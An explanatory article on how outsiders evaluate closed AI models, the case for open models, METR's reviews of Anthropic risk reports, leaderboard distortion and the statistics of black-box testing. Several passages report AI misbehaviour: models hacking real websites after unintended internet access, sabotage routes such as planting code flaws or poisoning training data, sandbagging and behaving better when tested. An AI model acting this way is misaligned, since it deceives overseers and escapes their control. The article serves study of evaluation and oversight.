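# Independent Scrutiny of Commercial AI Models and the Case for Open Alternatives

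## What can outsiders see of an AI model, and what makes a model open?

Independent scrutiny of an AI model is examination by people outside the company that built it. How much they can examine depends on what the company releases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models on their own servers and sell access to them. Customers send in text and get text back, but the developers of these closed models don't release the weights, the very large set of learned numbers that make up a model. Other companies publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it and change it. A few developers also publish the training data and code.

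Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are mostly closed. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index ranks models by a combined score over many tests. On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places and open-weight models, which anyone can download, held the next four, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### From training data to product

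Developers of closed models show little of how they build them, so the stages of building a model are easier to follow in one whose developers published them, such as the largest K2-Horizon model. The Institute of Foundation Models, part of a university in Abu Dhabi, released it with five smaller models in September 2026, and the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the work step by step.

Pre-training comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The K2 team used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in several languages, much of it synthetic (generated by software). The developer knows which sources went in, what the filters removed and how the model's error fell over time. For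 a closed model, the public gets at most a general description of the data. The K2 team notes that even developers who release weights rarely release the data or the decisions behind them.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at a given point. The K2 team published 68 checkpoints for the largest model, and researchers can use them to find out when an ability or an unwanted behavior first appeared. A closed developer can do the same in private, but its customers can use only the finished version. Selected testers sometimes get earlier access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the company gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5.

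Two more stages make the pre-trained model useful. In mid-training, the K2 team trained it on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text and raised the length of text it can handle at once to 512,000 tokens. In post-training, the team made five specialist versions, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions or declining to answer. Each version attempted tasks, a checking program scored the results, and training favoured whatever had succeeded. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model and used worked demonstrations to fill the remaining gaps. A developer therefore knows which behaviour it rewarded, while people outside a closed company have to guess from how the model behaves.

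Customers use the model with other software around it. The developer usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's words. Separate filters, or classifiers, screen inputs and outputs, and monitoring software checks for misuse. These additions can change a product a good deal while the weights stay the same. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is available to all customers, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

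Outsiders have difficulty telling these layers apart. When Fable refuses a question about a virus, the refusal may come from the model's training, the system prompt or a classifier. It may also be a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the document in which the company describes the models and their tests, acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless requests. Anthropic can switch the safeguards off to see what changes. It can also build a "helpful-only" version with reduced safety training, as it did to measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a simulated influence campaign, a test reported in that model's *System Card* (2026). The company also has records of alarms and incidents across its customers, while outsiders have only their own conversations.

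### Who the outside evaluators are

Some outsiders see more of a model than paying customers do. Academic researchers have long tested AI systems, but mostly ones with open weights, data and methods, according to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Specialist groups founded as non-profits include METR, which measures what AI agents can do on long tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test frontier models. Commercial auditors sell evaluations; the security firm Irregular, for example, assessed GPT-5. OpenAI has worked with all five organisations. Most evaluators work remotely through an interface, but a few have been embedded in a company, with some of the access that staff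 have.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The terms for what an evaluator can do with a model come from software testing. Black-box access means the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With it, an evaluator can ask a model several hundred questions about making a weapon and count the useful answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, argues that auditors should have at least this access because queries give concrete evidence about the actual system under audit. Casper and colleagues agree that queries are useful but doubt that they are sufficient. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so any set of test questions can miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers.

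Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next token, its raw reasoning text, or a version without safeguards. Token probabilities are useful for estimating how often rare behaviour occurs. Suppose a model produces one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing it. A tester who can obtain the probability of each token in that answer can multiply them to calculate how likely the answer is, even if it never appears during testing.

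The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is not settled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal scale on which access to raw reasoning text and to versions without safety training still counts as black-box. It therefore helps to check what an evaluator could access, whatever the label.

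White-box access is the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal activity and to retrain the model. An evaluator with this access can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples) until it stops refusing harmful requests, then measure what it can do. Safety training can stop a model from revealing knowledge without removing that knowledge, and retraining is one of the more direct ways to bring it out. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access.

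### Information that is not in the model

Even white-box access to a model's weights does not include a list of the documents used to train it or the company's reasons for releasing it. Casper and colleagues call access to this kind of material "outside-the-box": training data, code, documentation, details of deployment and the results of the company's own tests.

Charnock and colleagues list what an evaluator might ask for. This could include an estimate of how much training text with both peaceful and harmful uses got past the filters. For the product, they suggest the system prompt and the tools the model can use. For the safeguards, they suggest the thresholds at which filters act, the known weaknesses and the types of incident the company tracks. This information changes how an evaluator interprets a test result. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, the evaluator may be able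 to tell from the system prompt whether it lacked the knowledge or was instructed not to answer.

METR's work for Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows why outsiders may need more than access to a model. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface and ran five test tasks. One of its two main questions was whether AI had already dramatically sped up research at Anthropic while the company was developing the model. Prompting the model cannot answer that question, because it concerns work inside the company. For the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) also drew on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly on the basis of one test task and what Anthropic had told it. This evidence is better than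 queries alone would give, but part of it rests on Anthropic's own statements, and Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot verify what companies tell them.

### Degrees of openness

AI models vary in how open they are, and the least open are those that people can use only through a finished product. Mythos 5.1 came close to this for ordinary business customers in September 2026. According to Anthropic, only vetted users had direct access to the model, but it also powered Claude Security, a product available to all customers on Anthropic's enterprise plan. These customers could see what the product did with the model but could hardly test the model itself.

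Outsiders can test a model more extensively through a paid interface, which gives them black-box access with the safeguards on. Anyone with an account can write a program that sends Claude Fable 5.2 thousands of prompts and stores the replies. As of November 2026, Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens sent and $40 per million received.

The next category is open weights under a restrictive licence. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 for developers to download, fine-tune and run, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) explains that a firm that runs or fine-tunes models for paying customers needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months. The threshold counts all income, not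 just income from Kimi, so a large cloud company would need an agreement from the start. Use inside a company is exempt. This kind of condition limits who can earn money from the model but does little to hinder researchers who want to study it. Some other licences also restrict what people may use a model for. Many such terms have not yet come before a court, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the fully open OLMo models.

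Open weights released under a free licence don't carry those conditions. Huxiu reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, kept its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence. That licence lets anyone use, change, sell and pass on the model as long as the licence notice stays with it. Lambert reserves "open source" for releases that also include the data and training code, and so classes DeepSeek's models as open-weight.

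A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code and its training data, or enough information about the data for others to rebuild it. K2-Horizon is the current large-scale example. The K2 Team's November 2026 inventory lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 collections of code for the six models. The models carry the free Apache 2.0 licence. When Cornelißen (2026) checked the release the day after launch, in *K2 Horizon*, an article for the German site KIberblick, the largest model's page still promised its data, code and earlier checkpoints for later, and two of the linked datasets could not be accessed. The weights were usable at once, but anyone who wanted to reproduce the training would have had to wait.

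### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

Companies often call a model "open source" when they have released only its weights. The Open Source Initiative, the body behind the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 to settle the term. Under the Open Source Initiative's text, everyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the developer must also supply three things:

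- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, on approved terms;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The Open Source AI Definition does not require developers to share all their training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the requirement depends on what the law permits. A developer must share data that it may freely pass on and say where to find data that is public or for sale. It must describe data that it cannot share, such as medical records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a matching set from its own patients. Critics argue that anything less than all the data undermines reproducibility and transparency. The Initiative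 replies that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) noted that the point was still in dispute when the definition came out.

Most well-known "open" models fail to meet even this compromise. When volunteers tested the definition on existing systems, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both. Two years later, in August 2026, Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data information the definition asks for. DeepSeek V4-Pro therefore falls short despite its free licence. So does Kimi K3, whose revenue condition also conflicts with the freedom to use a model without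 asking permission. K2-Horizon, released after Mozilla's count, offers each kind of material the definition lists. The Initiative does not certify individual models, so others must judge whether K2-Horizon meets the definition in every detail.

### Two remedies

Cornelißen points out that on the day K2-Horizon appeared, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, which runs only on OpenAI's own systems. Finding out what Astra can do requires examining Astra itself, and anything beyond ordinary querying requires OpenAI's consent. The company's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The remedy of examining closed models directly addresses the systems that customers are using, but the developer largely sets the terms.

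The other remedy is open models. Anyone can study the inner workings of K2-Horizon and publish the findings without permission, but how much those findings reveal about Astra depends on how similar the two models are. Customers who do not trust OpenAI's account of Astra can also run K2-Horizon instead, if it is good enough for the job, whereas an audit of a closed model does not give them an alternative.

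## Why not rely on what developers report about their own models?

Developers of closed models already publish a lot about them. In its 186-page Risk Report from August 2026, Anthropic explains how its models might contribute to a catastrophe and why it thinks the risk is low. A reader might reasonably wonder what an outsider could add.

Advocates of outside evaluation argue that a developer has a stake in the result, any single team overlooks things, the developer chooses what to publish, and nobody else can repeat its tests. The evidence for these complaints is uneven. Much of it comes from METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since 2025 after seeing nonpublic material. The evidence is therefore mostly about one company, which chose to give an outside critic access.

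### The developer's stake in the result

A company that finds its model dangerous may have to delay the release, restrict who can use it or pay for stronger safeguards, while its competitors keep selling. The people who write the safety report work for that company. Even if none of them lies, the report will be biased if they stop checking a welcome result a little sooner than an unwelcome one.

If this happened often, an outsider who saw the same evidence should tend to reach a worse verdict than the company did. METR did not reach a worse verdict in its first review of a risk report. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and so helps cause a later catastrophe. The company considered nine routes to sabotage, such as planting hidden flaws in code or poisoning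 the training data of future models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review, sample data from its tests, and interviews with key employees. METR agreed that the risk was low. It also compared the public version with the unredacted one and thought the redactions were justified on balance.

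METR's review led Anthropic to make revisions. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, and the final version, written after the revisions, lists 3 significant and 9 minor. METR rated none of the remaining problems critical, meaning severe enough to make it reject the main conclusion.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, was harsher. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from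 such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its argument addressed the full automation of research but missed the possibility that AI might speed research up substantially before that point. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR kept its verdict in the updated review.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. More evidence had come in since the release of Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

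The miscounted answer favoured Anthropic, but a single slip in one survey could as easily reflect carelessness as bias. The weak argument is more informative. According to METR, Anthropic reached the right conclusion without adequate grounds, as one would expect from authors who already believed it and had little reason to challenge it. This seems to have done no harm with Opus 4.6, but it would matter much more with a model whose risk really was high.

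### What one team overlooks

Even a team with no stake in the outcome would miss things, because the people who design a test tend to share assumptions with the people who interpret it. In the pilot report, for example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and the company can read them for signs of bad intentions. METR replied that a simple motive might never need writing down, so Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. METR thought this unlikely in such a limited model, but the possibility slightly lowered its confidence in the company's conclusion.

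Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a model would gain from pretending to be weak. Anthropic thought this would rarely help a scheming model, because the company gives capable models more work and so more chances to do damage. METR thought a model might do it to mislead researchers about the longer trend while it waited for a better opportunity. A second reader is useful for questioning this kind of reasoning, even without new data.

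In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had not caught. It suspected that similar behaviour remained undetected. METR also worried about evaluation awareness, meaning that the model might recognise when it was being tested. If a model behaves well for that reason, the test results will be more reassuring than they should be. METR accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

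Anthropic's own disclosures are stronger evidence of blind spots than anything in these reviews. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, notes that in one evaluation Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a personal blog post about the same report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier. The gap led Anthropic to revise its assessment of chemical and biological risk.

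Anthropic volunteered these lapses, which also counts in favour of self-reporting. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, now credits the company with revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. It is also unclear whether an outsider would have found the lapses sooner. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied only on the company's internal version of the August report. Such a review can expose a bad argument, but finding an open internet connection that nobody at the company has noticed takes access to the logs or the test system.

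### What the developer leaves out

The August report also shows how a company can mislead readers without saying anything false. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). METR also had the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. The company then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

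The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses a threshold when its models' overall capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause of the increase. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

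Anthropic's public sentence was a fair statement of its best guess, but it left out that the guess was almost at the threshold and that the company thought the threshold might already have been crossed. Readers learned this nearly three months later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

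Selective disclosure can distort even a public ranking run by outsiders. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and calculates A's chance of beating B as A's strength divided by the sum of their strengths. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a rating more than beating a weak one.

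*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version of the model is equally good. If chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes would gradually correct the error if the developer released the same version it had tested, but Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available to customers.

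Developers also learn from the contests what users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of all the data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. To test how much this data helps, they trained models on mixtures containing different amounts of it. Raising its share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The experiment measures the advantage the data could give, but does not establish that Google or OpenAI used it this way. The researchers also found that the site had removed 205 models without notice, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Open-weight or fully open models made up 64 per cent of the 205.

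Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that its own model appeared too rarely. They disclose this, and that they entered private versions themselves to measure the effect. They mainly propose that the site publish every score permanently and cap the number of private versions, for example at three per developer at a time.

The Arena's operators rejected much of the criticism. They said that they had publicly described their testing of unreleased models since March 2024, that every developer was welcome to submit models, and that a developer who submitted fewer was not being treated unfairly. They also saw no sense in publishing scores for models that the public could not use. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism, at least if smaller developers knew about the offer. But someone reading the ranking still cannot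 tell whether a score was a developer's first attempt or the best of 27.

### Results that nobody else can reproduce

In most sciences, a second laboratory can repeat a surprising experiment, but the developer of a closed model may hold the only copy of the version it tested, the test questions and the scoring rules. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied largely on Anthropic's own information, as it later did for Mythos 5.2. That information included scores on 212 benchmarks, which METR could not practically repeat in its ten business days with the model. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

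For the pilot review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions the company's argument depended on and asked it to confirm them. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, which were confidential. The public therefore has to trust METR's reading of those answers instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is competent and independent, but third parties still cannot check the result.

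The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers make public. It scores each company out of 100, with one point for each indicator the company meets, such as disclosing where its training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may come from a stricter test and a different group of companies, because the researchers had changed some indicators and added companies. Among the 13 companies in the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use.

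Those gaps make the claims that companies do publish harder to check. If a company doesn't disclose its training data, for example, outsiders cannot rule out that its model scored well on a benchmark because the questions were in that data. A high score on the index also doesn't prove that a company's statements are true, since companies earn points for disclosing information whether or not anyone has verified it.

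### What developers say in reply

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepts that outside assessors are useful. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three roles for them: confirming the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, testing the same safety claim with their own methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks, particularly in highly specialised or classified subjects. The Forum maintains that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal ones, because a company's own teams know its systems and how it developed them far better than outsiders can.

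The Forum also describes practical limits. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and without shared technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating a test properly may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, some of which the developer may consider too sensitive to share. Repeating a test also takes time and computing power. Because models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, even a careful repetition will not produce exactly the same results.

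METR's experience supports much of this. Most of what it knew about Opus 4 came from Anthropic's staff and documents, and it could not have made the case about sabotage on its own. None of the arguments for outside evaluation requires a company to stop testing its own models, and outsiders can check that internal work only if the company has done it.

The Forum's position is less satisfactory on who decides when outsiders come in and how much they see. In its account, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals," which leaves the choice with the company whose claims are in question. The Forum suggests that limited checks may be enough for a model far from a critical threshold. But someone has to determine how far away the model is, and Anthropic's public account needed correcting on this point in August 2026.

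METR published its criticism of the argument about Opus 4.6 in May, after the model had been in public use for months, so it could not have influenced the release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz points out that it had not done so for the August report.

Companies may also control whether a review is published at all. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. They expect different terms in future. Still, when a developer holds a veto, readers see only the reviews it allowed and, as with the 27 versions of Llama 4, cannot know whether there were others.

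## What can researchers learn by querying a closed model, and what stands in their way?

METR needed an invitation from Anthropic to review its risk reports, but researchers can query a model that is already on sale without one. They open an account, send prompts and record the replies, and the developer can't veto what they publish. But they see far less than METR did, so their results depend heavily on how well they design the test.

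### Building a black-box study

A research team that wants to know how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice about combining medicines first has to decide what counts as dangerous. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, recommends in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), its guidance for outside evaluators, that such definitions be settled before testing starts. Different definitions can produce different failure rates from the same replies. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), for example, calculates the rate in three ways: first counting only harmful replies, then adding replies that failed to refuse, then adding gibberish.

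Next, the team needs prompts, preferably varied ones, because a quirk shared by similar questions could distort the result. It is safer to write new questions and keep them private, because outsiders usually can't check whether a published question was in a closed model's training data.

To estimate what ordinary customers experience, the team should write prompts the way customers do. To find the most a model can do, the team may need to rewrite the prompts over several rounds until the model stops refusing or misunderstanding them. Under the governments' guidance, evaluators should record each change so that readers can judge whether the final test was fair.

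Most teams can't read thousands of replies, so they often use another language model to grade them. They should compare the model's grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Automatic grading can also lead researchers to measure whatever is easy to score. A grading model can easily detect whether a reply about medicines includes a warning, but a reply with a warning may still recommend a dangerous dose.

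A model may answer the same prompt safely nine times and dangerously the tenth, so researchers ask each question repeatedly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty: the choice of questions and the chance variation between replies. Repetition reduces only the chance variation. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly from easy to hard, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repetition alone can't cut the variance in this example by more than two thirds, so researchers need more questions to reduce it further.

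Researchers should report error bars with the failure rate they measure. If 200 of 1,000 independent questions produce a dangerous reply, the estimated failure rate is 20 per cent, with a standard error of the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 17.5 to 22.5 per cent.

This calculation is too optimistic if the questions come in related groups. If 100 questions are each asked in ten languages, the 1,000 results are not independent, because a model that fails a question in English will probably fail it in French too. Miller, who works at Anthropic, found that allowing for such groups nearly doubled the standard error on a multilingual mathematics test and tripled it on a reading test.

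Small tests are especially unreliable for ranking models. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in a prompt, using at most 22 prompts per model, and ranked them by how consistently they gave the same list when asked again. Sarkar then repeatedly redrew the set of prompts at random and re-ranked the models. The study could identify the least consistent model, which stayed last in 99 per cent of the redrawn tests, but not the most consistent, because the top two each kept their place in only 68 per cent.

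### What a clean result can prove

Even if none of the chatbot's replies about medicines in a test is dangerous, its failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of getting n clean replies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean replies, the bound is therefore one failure in 1,000. A model that failed at that rate would still give 3,000 clean replies in a row about one time in twenty.

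If each of a product's billion users asked one question about combining medicines, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would produce about a million dangerous answers. If only one user in 100 asked, it would produce about 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 trials can't show that. To get the upper bound down to one expected failure in a billion questions, the team would need three billion trials without a failure. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

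Even the bound of 3/n holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of one question establish much less than three thousand independent trials. Real users will also ask things the team never thought of, and some will try hard to get round the safeguards. A model may also behave better when it detects a test than it does with customers.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test result with no failures should change someone's mind. Kaur, who works in a security firm's research lab, compares a riskier model with one that fails half as often, using 520 prompts, the size of a public test called AdvBench. If the riskier model fails 1 per cent of the time, the safer one is about 14 times as likely to finish without a failure, which makes such a result strong evidence. If the riskier model fails 0.1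 per cent of the time, the safer one is only about 1.3 times as likely to do so. A test of this size is therefore informative about common failures but provides very little evidence about rare ones.

One remedy is to send more prompts, but better attacks may let researchers learn as much from fewer. Kaur imagines an attack that works 90 per cent of the time on an unsafe model and 10 per cent of the time on a safe one. A single failed attempt would be as informative as roughly 4,400 ordinary prompts aimed at a one-in-1,000 failure. These numbers are illustrative, and an attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models would not help researchers tell them apart.

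Querying a model is much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. One dangerous reply that others can reproduce proves that the model can give it, but a model could still give such a reply after thousands of safe ones.

### Did ChatGPT get worse in 2023?

An early attempt to track a closed model over time shows how easily a black-box test can mislead. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the study, they asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The model's accuracy fell from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June. Scientific American reported the result in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

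Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 per cent. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. They concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that the usual guess had changed.

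Chen and colleagues revised the study to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. In June, GPT-4 classified almost 99 per cent of the numbers as composite, so its accuracy was close to chance.

The March score of 84 per cent seems inconsistent with the claim that GPT-4 was then just guessing "prime". The choice of composites probably explains part of the difference. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites in the range, including even numbers and multiples of five, which the March version identified as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, so none of theirs was easy to identify.

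The clearest change was in how GPT-4 followed instructions. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, its answers averaged 638 characters in March but fewer than four in June, when it replied only yes or no. The instruction raised its accuracy by 24.4 percentage points in March and by 0.1 in June. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result but regarded it as a change in behaviour, which developers regularly alter through fine-tuning, rather than a loss of ability. Someone who can only query a model will often struggle to tell the two apart, and either one causes problems for a business whose software depends on the old behaviour.

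### When the model changes or disappears

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI offered dated snapshots of its models, which at the time it kept for only a few months. Both of the GPT-3.5 versions in the study are no longer available, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). The researchers published their prompts and the replies, so others can still rescore the old answers, but nobody can ask those versions new questions. Narayanan and Kapoor could run their test with composite numbers because the models were still available.

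Model retirement affects a large body of research. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) covers 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42 per cent of them, the company had retired the model before publication or was due to retire it within two years. Only 2.9 per cent of the mentions were of a model already retired at publication, but the share was much higher for some models. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 for retirement on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release.

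Open models that a company hosts can disappear from its service even faster. Sarkar found that four of the eight in the ranking study were no longer available on the commercial service within ten weeks. Unlike with a retired closed model, researchers can in principle still repeat the work by downloading the weights and running the models elsewhere, though different hardware or software may alter the results.

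A silent update is harder to handle than an announced retirement because researchers may not know that their results no longer apply. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a tiny request every hour to 189 commercial model services and recorded the probabilities for a single token of the reply. Over more than four months, they detected 37 suspected changes that the providers had not announced. They asked some of the providers about these changes. Two said they could not share details, and one of those added that it made changes regularly.

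Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so they mostly concern companies that host other developers' models. The method is also grey-box, since it needs token probabilities, which not every closed developer supplies. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that uses only the text of replies. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, because a slight change to the model can shift how often each answer appears. The paper reports a trial on 131 services, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier black-box methods. Such monitoring can reveal that something changed, but researchers still have to rerun their tests to find out what.

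### Costs, bans and lawsuits

Finding rare failures by querying a model costs much more than finding common ones. If each question about medicines takes 100 tokens and each reply 500, 3,000 trials on Claude Fable 5.2 cost about $62 at Anthropic's November 2026 prices. Three million trials, enough to bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, would cost about $62,000, not counting the cost of grading the replies.

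A bigger worry for many researchers is that the company will close their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They found that the terms of service for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited many of the techniques that safety researchers use, such as getting round a model's safeguards. Companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, but can also use them to ban researchers. The team knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research.

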